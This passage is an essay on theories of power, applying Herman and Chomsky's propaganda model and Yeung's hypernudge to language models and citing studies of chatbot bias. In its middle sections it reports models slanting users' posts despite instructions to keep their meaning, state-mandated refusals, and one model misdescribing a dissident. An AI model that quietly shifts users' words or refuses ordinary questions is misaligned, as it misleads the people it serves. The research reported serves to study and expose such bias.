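Kuran's account differs from Scott's in two ways. The poor in Sedaka knew what their neighbours thought, while the people in Kuran's model may each believe they are almost alone in their opinion. Kuran also thought that preference falsification can eventually change private opinions. If nobody voices the case against a policy, children grow up without hearing it, and they may sincerely support what their parents only pretended to support. Here Kuran comes close to Lukes, because the parents' fear ends up shaping what their children believe.

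A government may also not need anyone to believe what it says. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen studied the cult of President Hafez al-Assad in Syria for *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999). Official statements called him the country's "premier pharmacist". Neither ordinary Syrians nor the officials who repeated such claims believed them. Wedeen argued that the absurdity helped the regime. People who repeat a plausible statement may believe it, but when they publicly repeat an absurd one, they show each other that the regime can make them do it.

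Haifeng Huang proposed a similar explanation for China in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). A state that can afford to fill every school and newspaper with dull messages shows that it has the resources to deal with protesters. In his survey of Chinese university students, those with more exposure to state propaganda were not more satisfied with the government, but they rated its ability to keep order more highly and were less willing to take part in dissent. This is a correlation, so other differences between the students may explain it. If Huang is right, propaganda has a positive M on Dahl's measure because it makes protest less likely. But it does this by changing what people believe about the state's strength, without changing what they want.

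### List experiments on support for Putin

If people lie to pollsters out of fear, researchers can try asking in a way that hides each person's answer. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) describe doing this in Russia with list experiments. They randomly divided respondents to a national survey into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, and the other saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin's. The interviewer asked how many of the politicians each person supported, but not which ones.

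In January 2015 the group without Putin on its list supported 1.11 politicians on average, and the group with Putin supported 1.92. Adding his name raises a person's count by one if that person supports him and by nothing otherwise. The average increase is therefore the share who support him:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%

When interviewers asked directly, 86% of respondents said they supported Putin. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016) reported this and similar results, and concluded that his support was mostly sincere.

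The method is imprecise because each group's average contains random error, and subtracting one average from the other combines the errors. With about 1,600 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 81% ran from 70% to 91%, so the experiment could not have detected a small amount of lying. The method also fails to hide some answers, since someone who sees the longer list and says "none" reveals that they do not support Putin.

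When Frye and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the list estimates were between 9 and 23 points below the direct ones. It looked as though many Russians had started to lie. But the researchers had also run placebo tests, using the same experiment to ask about people nobody had an obvious reason to lie about, such as the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

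| Survey | Person | Direct question | List estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% or 48% | 23 or 21 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Support for Brezhnev dropped as much on the list as support for Putin did. The likely cause is artificial deflation, a tendency to count too few items as a list gets longer. In June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the drop was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro. If deflation affected both men equally, lying about Putin could account for the remaining 7 points. The researchers also tried lists of everyday statements instead of politicians, and the drops were 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, a difference of −2. Given the margins of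 error, neither difference is clearly distinct from zero.

Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested than that Russians were lying about Castro and Brezhnev too. They are not certain, because lists may deflate support more for some politicians than for others. In 2021, the list and direct estimates of support for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny were close together, at roughly 15–23%. If lists deflate everyone's support, which is the assumption that makes Putin's support look sincere, then Navalny's true support was higher than this and some Russians were hiding it.

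There are other reasons for caution. Frye and colleagues mention an online survey in which a similar list experiment appeared to inflate Putin's support instead of deflating it. Only 43% of the people their interviewers approached in June 2022 agreed to take part, and if Putin's opponents refused more often than his supporters, neither kind of question would have picked up that missing opposition. Approval in direct polls has stayed high since, and IStories (2024) reports that the Levada Center, the pollster that also ran these experiments, found 85–87% approval in 2024.

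The Putin experiments challenge the assumption that support for an autocrat must be a lie. They do not count against Lukes, who would expect sincere support if power had formed people's wants. A list experiment can show at most whether people are hiding their preferences from an interviewer, not how they came to have them.

### Replies to Scott

In his 2005 chapters, Lukes accepted Scott's point that subordinate people often put on an act, but replied that real consent or resignation may exist alongside it. His objection is sound but limited. Scott's examples show that many people who seem convinced are not, but they don't show how many others are.

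Scott's argument is also hard to test, a weakness Polsby had found in Lukes's. Scott counts dissent that a researcher hears in private as a hidden transcript, but if the researcher hears none, Scott can say that the people did not trust the researcher enough. He avoided making his theory untestable by granting that private talk might in principle agree with the official values. He thought this unlikely under slavery, serfdom and similar systems, but a researcher who had lived for years among people under such a system and heard only agreement would have evidence against him.

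The political theorist Timothy Mitchell made a deeper objection in 1990, that Scott treats the mind as a private place where people stay free while power controls only their behaviour. But people learn what to resent, and what to call unfair, from the society that subordinates them. The poor in Sedaka had learned to expect charity and harvest work from the rich, and the machines violated those expectations. If Mitchell is right, even a perfect record of private talk would not show what people would want without power over them.

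Scott supported his view by quoting Gaventa, who had called the Appalachian miners' resignation "not irrational". But Gaventa did not draw the same conclusion. In the "power cube", his 2006 framework for activists and researchers, he kept a category of "invisible power", which works through people's beliefs and their sense of their own place. He treated it as one of several forms of power that campaigners may have to deal with together. For example, a group may win a seat on a council while its members still doubt that they deserve it.

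Psychologists have tested the thick version more directly. In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, according to which people need to see their social arrangements as fair, even when they do badly out of them. Jost and colleagues added in 2003 that this need may sometimes be strongest among the disadvantaged, because it is uncomfortable to suffer under a system and also think it unjust. They found that Americans with low incomes were more likely than richer ones to believe that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard. In 2015 Jojanneke van der Toorn and colleagues reported that people who felt powerless tended to see authorities and inequality as more legitimate.

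The larger tests have gone against the 2003 claim. Mark Brandt (2013) tested whether low-status people regard their social system as more legitimate than high-status people do, using surveys of about 150,000 people in the United States and many other countries. On average the difference was close to zero or ran the other way. This supports Scott against the strongest form of the theory. But thick false consciousness does not require the poor to be more convinced than the rich. If 60% of the rich and 50% of the poor think a system is fair, that half of the poor may still be mistaken about what the system does to them. Surveys also record what people tell strangers, which Scott would count as part of the public transcript.

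Chuma Owuamalam and colleagues propose that disadvantaged people who defend a system often do so because they hope to rise within it, not because they have a special need to justify it. Their explanation resembles Scott's exception for young men who expect to become elders. He regarded such cases as rare, but in a country where many poor people expect that they or their children will get rich, sincere support for inequality could be common. Whether that support is a mistake would then depend partly on how many of them rise.

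## Herman and Chomsky's case: commercial filters, from newspapers to language models

Lukes asked anyone who claims that power shaped people's wants to name the mechanism. In Saltmere this is easy, because the hotel company paid for the newspaper. Most newspapers have no such backer, and their editors usually believe that they print what is true and important. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) that the American news media still favour the views of the government and large companies, without anyone having to order it.

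They called their explanation the propaganda model. It consists of five filters, which are institutional pressures that select content without any order from above.

The first filter is ownership. In early nineteenth-century Britain, radical newspapers reached working-class readers across the country, and the government failed to stop them with libel prosecutions, security bonds and special taxes. It repealed the taxes between 1853 and 1869. New local dailies then appeared, but for the rest of the century none was a working-class paper. The historians James Curran and Jean Seaton attributed this to the rising cost of starting a newspaper. A national weekly had cost under £1,000 to set up in 1837, but a London daily cost about £50,000 in 1867, and people who can raise that much money seldom want to print attacks on wealth.

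Advertising is the second filter. A paper that advertisers like can sell for less than it costs to produce, which puts rivals that depend on sales alone at a disadvantage, and advertisers like content that puts readers in a mood to buy. The third filter is sourcing. Reporters need a cheap, steady supply of news, which governments and large firms provide. The fourth, flak, covers the complaints, libel suits and threats to withdraw advertising or a television licence that follow an unwelcome story. The fifth is a shared ideology, which in 1988 was anti-communism. It made journalists slow to criticize American attacks on small countries that Washington had labelled communist.

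A journalist can work under all five filters with complete integrity, as Herman and Chomsky said many did. *The Propaganda Model* (Herman, 2003) describes the result as a decentralized market system and calls the media's intentions "an unmeasurable red herring". Theorists who think that power requires intention would reject that dismissal.

### Paired examples

To show that the media select news in a biased way, Herman and Chomsky compared pairs of similar events in which the American government had opposite interests. In the early 1980s the Polish government, a Soviet ally, cracked down on the Solidarity trade union. At about the same time Turkey's military government, an American ally, cracked down on Turkish unions just as brutally, according to Herman. American media treated the Polish crackdown as a major story that deserved condemnation and paid little attention to the Turkish one.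 Herman added that American editors lost interest in Polish workers after communism fell, when the workers were struggling against a government friendly to the West.

No two events are alike. A Soviet invasion of Poland could have started a war in Europe, which is a good reason to give Poland more space. A long series of pairs with the same imbalance in coverage makes such explanations less likely, but it doesn't show which filter caused the imbalance. *The legacy of Edward Herman* (2018), a sympathetic assessment, lists among the book's weaknesses the lack of evidence that the filters cause media content. Klaehn, Godler and colleagues (2018), in *The Propaganda Model and Black Boxes?*, debated whether researchers need to observe the filters in operation. Meeting Lukes's demand for a mechanism does require observing them.

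The filters are meant to explain how the media can lean one way without a conspiracy, though critics often misread Herman and Chomsky as alleging one. Daniel Hallin, a scholar of journalism, and the historian Walter LaFeber made the better objection that many Americans went on opposing President Reagan's policy in Central America throughout the 1980s, so the media had apparently failed to manufacture their consent. Herman answered that the propaganda model is a model of "media behavior and performance, not of media effects". He said that *Pravda* was propaganda even though many Soviet citizens disbelieved it.

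This is a fair reply, but then the propaganda model cannot support Lukes on its own. The model explains why a newspaper's content leans one way, but not whether that content changes what readers want. Herman also didn't keep to this reply. In the same article he wrote that the system creates enough confusion and apathy for elite programmes to go ahead, which is a claim about effects and needs evidence about readers.

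Researchers can test some of the filters separately in a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. They can ask the model the same question many times, change one thing and compare the answers. A comparable test of an American newspaper would require rerunning its coverage of 1984 with a different owner, which nobody can do.

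### Owners and the instructions they write

The cost of entry acts as a filter much as it did for newspapers, because few organizations can afford to train a leading model. But some companies publish their models' weights (the numbers a model has learned), so anyone with a modest budget can alter a copy. Victorian radicals had no comparable way to adapt an established newspaper such as *The Times*.

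The owner of a chatbot also has more direct control than the owner of a newspaper, who depends on editors and reporters who may argue, leak or resign. A company can change a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies each question and that users normally don't see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's instructions and said the change was unauthorized. The change was crude, and users noticed it almost at once.

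A less obvious case comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute. It examined "Explain this post", a button on the social network X that has Grok supply background on a user's post. X had published the instructions behind the button, including four guidelines for a good response. The researchers took 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and sent each one to Grok five times with these instructions. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, 1,170 in all. A second AI model then classified each claim as for abortion rights, against them or neutral.

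When a post favoured abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, more than half the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for similarities between claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support an anti-abortion post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

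They then removed the guidelines one at a time. Only the instruction to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives made a significant difference to the slant. ("Based" is internet slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think.) That instruction added an estimated 20 points to the gap, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant.

This is much better evidence than a pair of news stories, because the posts and the model stayed the same while one sentence changed. That let the researchers find the cause, within some limits. They tested a single topic, reproduced the feature through xAI's programming interface, did not record what X's users saw, and relied on an AI model to judge the claims.

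The guideline doesn't mention abortion. Whoever wrote it may have had no opinion on the subject and no idea it would tilt the answers. Because the guideline is an order, it falls outside the propaganda model in one way, but its effect on abortion posts resembles a filter's, since nobody had to ask for that effect. The researchers also think European law probably wouldn't cover such a slant. The EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk when someone intends them to influence an election or how people vote, and nobody designed this feature for that purpose.

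### Advertising

Companies that sell chatbots have earned much of their money from subscriptions and businesses that pay to use their models. This weakens the advertising filter, since a customer who pays directly can leave if the answers get worse. But in January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test labelled advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that they would not influence the answers.

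Even if a company keeps that promise, advertising can affect what it trains its systems to do. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace how this happened at YouTube. Its recommendation system at first favoured videos that people clicked on, but around 2011 and 2012 the company switched to favouring those that kept people watching. It had a good reason, since clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and a commercial one, since longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. The choice of what to measure affected what millions of people saw, without any advertiser having to ask for a particular video.

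A chatbot company that depends on advertising would have a similar reason to favour answers that keep people talking. Someone who hears that their political opinions are sensible may stay longer than someone who hears an awkward fact. The filter in *Manufacturing Consent* removes what advertisers dislike, whereas a chatbot trained to keep people talking would tell the socialist and the conservative different things and reinforce what each already thinks.

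YouTube's history is a precedent, but it does not show that advertising has altered any chatbot's political answers. Researchers could test for such an effect by asking the free and paid versions of one chatbot the same questions, if both run on the same model. They would also need to repeat the questions over months, because if a company trains one model for all its customers, any effect would also appear in the answers given to those who see no advertisements.

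### Where the text comes from

Herman and Chomsky thought that reporters rely on governments partly because official information is cheap. Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they need enormous amounts of text. They take much of it from the open web, where many good newspapers charge for access and state media generally don't. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles.

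Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, followed this material from Chinese newspapers into chatbots. They combined about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to central government scripts with nearly 200,000 from an app that teaches the thought of President Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that overlapped with these texts.

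About 3.1 million documents matched, which was 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer could not remove them just by blocking official addresses.

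Companies don't reveal exactly what data they used to train their commercial models, so the researchers gave several of the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. That rate is at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so the models had probably seen the articles in training.

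To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, a model with public weights that had been trained on little Chinese text. One copy was trained on the scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the first copy answered that China is a democracy, whereas the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents still described it as an autocratic state.

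The researchers then ran a comparison similar to Herman's paired examples. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

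In their last study, the researchers asked models similar questions about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of some language. The models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, the local language made little difference or produced slightly harsher answers. This is evidence against the more innocent explanation that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country. If that were the whole cause, the models should also have described Norway more favourably in Norwegian.

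A comparison of countries cannot show what caused the difference, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone. Repression could also affect training text even if none of it were scripted by the state, because people who are afraid write carefully. A model trained on their public posts learns mainly what Scott called the public transcript. That would still be an effect of state power, but blocking propaganda would not remove it.

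The comparison with newspapers holds better for sourcing than for any other filter. The main difference is that developers can revisit their choice of sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains how the developers of a multilingual model filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. One of their reasons was Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian material, which a French government agency exposed in 2024. They also argued that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so text from the Russian web gives a false impression of agreement. But a developer who filters must somehow decide what counts as propaganda, and the paper points to rulings by Latvia's media regulator, which means that one state's judgment affects how much of another state's text is included.

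Developers can also pay for better text, as OpenAI did when it signed licences with the Associated Press in 2023 and News Corp in 2024. Licensed journalism is likely to be more accurate than scraped propaganda, but if Herman and Chomsky were right about commercial newspapers, that journalism has already passed through all five filters.

### Flak and censorship

In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, after users publicized historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive images. This was flak in the original sense, because complaints from the public and the press led the company to change its product although no law required it to. Such flak is probably more effective against a chatbot than against a newspaper, because anyone can provoke an embarrassing answer and post a picture of it, and the company can change every later answer at once.

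Governments can do it too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't forbid companies to sell other models to the public. But a company that wants government contracts has a reason to avoid answers that officials might call biased, much as a broadcaster had a reason to think about its licence.

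China goes well beyond flak. Since August 2023, its rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects the government is known to censor.

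When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest rate among the five American models was 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than a refusal. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

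Training text might explain some of this, since decades of censorship have removed a lot from the Chinese web. Pan and Xu therefore asked the questions in English as well. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than whether the company was Chinese. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. It should not have shrunk if the Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect.

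Pan and Xu stress that they observed existing models and did not show that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, for example, came from a university, which may also explain why it was more open. Still, the rules are hard to avoid as an explanation, because the regulator audits companies' answers on sensitive subjects and publicly reports that it made them improve their filters.

The propaganda model fits worst here. Herman and Chomsky wanted to explain bias where there is no censor, and they thought propaganda much easier to recognize where the state controls the media. China censors the language model companies it regulates, and its newspapers may also affect the answers of models from American companies it doesn't regulate. The second route is closer to what Herman and Chomsky had in mind, and users are less likely to notice it, whereas people who get a refusal at least know there is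 something to look for.

### Shared assumptions

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to behave like an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers also write rules about how the model should handle contested subjects, and may use another AI model to apply them. The people who write the rules and rate the answers could pass on assumptions they all share, as editors once passed on anti-communism to young reporters. Doing so may not take many examples. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* cites earlier research in which a small number of ideologically biased training examples shifted a model's positions, including on topics the examples did not cover.

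Some of these rules are public, unlike the assumptions of a newsroom in 1988. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how they want their models to behave, so outsiders can read the rules and complain. A published rule can still have effects that nobody predicts from reading it, as the "based insights" guideline did.

The best evidence for shared assumptions comes from another part of the Oxford study. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models from five families either improve people's posts or write new ones from short arguments, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the score of each original with that of the model's version. They kept only the pairs in which the model's version was still on the writer's side, so they were measuring changes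 in how strongly it took that side.

Nearly every model moved the posts in a consistent direction on nearly every topic. Google's Gemma 3, for instance, pushed posts towards feminism and abortion rights and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly pushed posts the same way, which the researchers think may come from training on much the same internet text. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted how it would edit, with a correlation of 0.41. The models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked but edited posts against it, so an audit that only asked for their opinions would miss this slant.

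The study doesn't separate the effect of internet text from that of ratings and rules, which would require comparing the same model before and after its training as an assistant. The causes of national differences are just as hard to separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models rate political figures and finds that the ratings vary with both the language of the question and the developer's region. Those two usually go together, and a developer's region affects its choice of training text as well as its rules.

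The Oxford results also do not confirm Herman and Chomsky's propaganda model. Herman expected media to lean one way on subjects where the elite is united, such as global trade, taxation and economic policy. He expected more variety on subjects that divide elites, such as abortion and gun control. Most of the 13 topics are of this second kind, and only the minimum wage is plainly about economic policy. On abortion, Grok's explanations and Gemma's edits leaned in opposite directions. A proper test of the propaganda model would have language models edit posts about trade agreements, military aid and taxes on wealth.

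### From slanted posts to changed opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also calculated what small edits might do to a whole social network. In their model, people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see in other people's posts, which an AI system has edited. The simplest version has two numbers. The first, λ, is the weight that people give to their original opinion. The second, m, is how much of the writer's opinion survives editing, while the rest moves towards a point that the AI system treats as neutral. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the average effect of editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by

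(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose average support for some policy is 0.40, the AI system's neutral point is 0.60, and editing moves each post a fifth of the way there, so m is 0.8. One round of editing raises average support by 0.04. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, and average support ends up near 0.46. The effect grows because people adopt part of what they read and post it, and the system then edits it again. In simulations on real networks of users, with Gemma editing the posts of 60% of them, the shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the effect of one round.

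These simulations, however, represent users as numbers, and the formula assumes that users move towards what they read. The simulations therefore show how far opinion would move if people responded that way. Real people may discount a post that sounds like a machine wrote it, or take no interest in the subject. Testing the assumption requires experiments on readers.

The other studies also did not measure what users believed after reading the models' answers. Waight and colleagues found the Chinese slant when they used real people's questions, so users probably encounter it. Pan and Xu recorded the models' answers and refusals. All of these studies examined output, as Herman did, and his point about *Pravda* applies to them.

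Chatbot users may be easier to persuade than readers of *Pravda* were, because Soviet citizens knew who published the paper and could discount what it said. When a chatbot repeats a sentence from a government script, it usually doesn't name the government as the source, and it uses the same tone as it would for a recipe or a train time. Waight and colleagues call this laundering. Users can't discount a source they don't know about, and the company that sells the chatbot may not know about it either.

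## Yeung's case: personalized choice architecture

Herman and Chomsky's filters affect what people read. A company can also influence people by how it arranges their options, even if everything it tells them is true. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such arrangements choice architecture. In *Nudge* (2008), they defined a nudge as a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without removing any options or significantly changing financial incentives, and that is easy and cheap to avoid. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, but not by banning the cake or doubling its price.

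The fruit stays in front whatever a customer does. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) wrote about arrangements that respond to what people do. She compared a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either, but the hump then does nothing more, and it slows ambulances as much as everyone else. When a driver misses a turn, Google Maps uses the car's position and live traffic data to suggest a new route. Yeung called this kind of personalized, continually updated arrangement a hypernudge.

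### How the loop works

A hypernudge is a loop in which a system collects data about a person, infers what that person is likely to do, rearranges the options, observes the response and updates its inferences. Yeung pointed out that the system can use each response to adjust that person's options, and can combine it with millions of others to adjust everyone's. The company can also keep the data for some other purpose. The arrangement of options matters a great deal when people can't look at all of them. According to figures Yeung cites from 2015, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at 300.

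Suppose Saltmere's hotel company runs a free app that suggests what to do on Saturdays, and the company would rather residents used its pool than the beach. Ana is a keen sea swimmer. When the app shows a plain list, people with habits like hers choose the pool 10% of the time. The company has also tried two cards at the top of the screen. One gives the wind forecast and mentions that the pool is sheltered, and 3 of the 10 people like Ana who saw it booked the pool. The other shows people how many of their neighbours are going to the pool, and 4 of the 14 people like Ana who saw it booked. The app shows Ana whichever card has the better record, and adds her response to that record.

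| Saturday | Card | Ana's choice | Wind card's record | Neighbours card's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ana | – | – | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| 1 | Wind | Beach | 3 of 11 (27%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| 2 | Neighbours | Pool | 3 of 11 (27%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| 3 | Neighbours | Pool | 3 of 11 (27%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

On the fourth Saturday the app preselects the pool as well, so Ana has to tap twice more to choose the beach. Nobody has forbidden the beach, changed a price or told her anything false. If the last percentage is right for her, the company's power over her Saturday is 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28 on Dahl's measure. Her refusal on the first Saturday helped the app find a card that worked, though the company never needed to know why it worked. The refusal also affected what the next person like her would see.

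### Why notice and consent may not help

The usual legal safeguard is to tell people what a service will do with their data and let them accept or refuse. Yeung thinks this fails for hypernudges. She cites an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they accept. Even then, they would have to judge hundreds of services one at a time, although much of the harm comes from the combined effect of many small disclosures. People are also unsure how much they value privacy and take cues from defaults and page design, so a company can use these to nudge them into consenting to its hypernudges.

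Companies often don't know in advance what they will do with the data. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether emotions spread between people. Facebook said the users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung replies that they could not reasonably have expected such an experiment when they signed up, and that Facebook probably hadn't thought of it then either.

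She also argues that agreeing to data collection is not agreeing to deception. She imagines a cafeteria manager who puts up a sign explaining that the healthier food is at the front to make customers more likely to choose it. The sign makes the arrangement honest, but Yeung expects it to weaken the effect. She then imagines Facebook announcing that its feed favours certain election candidates, a practice the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called digital gerrymandering. Users who stayed might count as having agreed, but only if they had read the announcement.

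Yeung doubts that even willing use settles the matter. She compares it to the relationship between addicted gamblers and casinos, which study their customers closely to give them what they want. This part of her argument is the closest to Lukes, because the casino relies on the gambler's wants.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *Online Manipulation* (2019) mentions a news report that Facebook let advertisers reach vulnerable teenagers when they felt "worthless". Such advertising may cost teenagers money, but the three scholars think the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

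By their definition, Google Maps doesn't manipulate drivers, because they know it is guiding them and want it to. Saltmere's app is harder to classify. Ana can see the card about her neighbours, but she can't tell that the company chose it because people like her tend to give in to it.

### Persistence and benefit

Yeung's term covers both of these systems. In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, the economist Stuart Mills (2022) complains that later writers have used the term for almost any digital influence. He argues that personalization cannot be the defining feature because it needs very little technology. In one study, school districts sent students text messages about their applications for college aid, worded according to how far each student had got. Mills doesn't count this as a hypernudge because the messages changed only at fixed intervals.

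He redefines hypernudges as systems of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. They differ from ordinary nudges mostly in their persistence. A speed hump stops affecting drivers once they have passed it, and a person who declines to become an organ donor isn't then asked to donate only their kidneys. A hypernudge continues after people resist it, and often they can stop it only by leaving the service, which on a social network can mean losing touch with friends. The name is awkward because Thaler and Sunstein define nudges as easy and cheap to avoid, and a system made entirely of such nudges may not be.

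Mills also thinks personalization can help people, because a single arrangement for everybody will suit some and harm others. One message meant to encourage saving failed with a minority who took it as permission to spend more now, and a system that learned who they were could avoid sending it to them. He adds that several experiments have found nudges still work when people know about them, which counts against Yeung's prediction about the cafeteria sign. He knew of no such test of a hypernudge.

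Whether users benefit depends on what the system is designed to achieve. Google Maps is designed to find a fast route, which is what the driver wants. The Saltmere app would become just as good at predicting Ana, but it would be designed to increase pool bookings. In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes treats nudging as a way some people have power over others and asks who gets to nudge whom, a question that applies even when the results are good.

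### How much nudges change what people do

Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily strong but doesn't measure their strength. The evidence on ordinary nudges is less impressive than it once looked. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues pooled many studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the baseline group to about its 67th percentile. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes this meta-analysis as the most comprehensive of its kind, with over 440 effect sizes from more than 200 studies.

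But researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so the average of published results is too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this. The average fell to 0.04, about the 52nd percentile, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. With only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11.

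Their corrected data were about equally likely whether or not nudges have an average effect, so they had not shown that nudges fail, though their title is easy to misread that way. They found strong evidence against an effect for nudges that provide information. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the options, which are the kind a feed or a shopping app mainly relies on.

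Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found averages close to zero, but thought the average was the wrong thing to look at because effects vary so much. They named defaults as an exception. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Johnson and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found that people choose an option more often when it is preselected.

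Wide variation in a nudge's effects is an opportunity for anyone building a hypernudge. Suppose the neighbours card raises pool bookings by 10 points among half of Saltmere's residents and lowers them by 10 among the other half, who dislike crowds, so that its average effect is zero. An app that learned who disliked crowds and showed the card only to the others would raise bookings across the town by 5 points. However, Szaszi and colleagues warn that much of the variation between studies may come from publication bias, which would leave less for such an app to exploit.

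Government "nudge units" provide a better estimate, because some of them kept a record of every trial they ran. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 126 trials by two American units, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The average nudge in the journals increased the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. In the units' trials, the increase was 1.4 points. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The 2020 version of the paper gives the median size of a nudged group as 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the units' trials. A small trial can usually produce a statistically significant result only if its estimate is large, so the small trials that reach a journal tend to have inflated estimates.

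The 1.4-point figure may understate what a platform could do. The units mostly sent letters and emails, and could rarely change a default. A platform sets all its own defaults, can test them on millions of people, and can quickly try again. But the effects of many nudges don't necessarily add up, because people may stop noticing them or get annoyed.

### From steered choices to changed wants

Even a strong nudge might change only a choice. Ana can book the pool on Saturday and still love the sea as much as before. In Baumann and Cramer's terms, her goal for the day has changed but her preferences have not. Research on exercise supports this. *Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior*, a review of attempts to get adults to move more, finds that prompts to take the stairs seem to lose some of their effect once the prompts are removed. The reviewers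 suggest this may be because people have not yet formed a habit.

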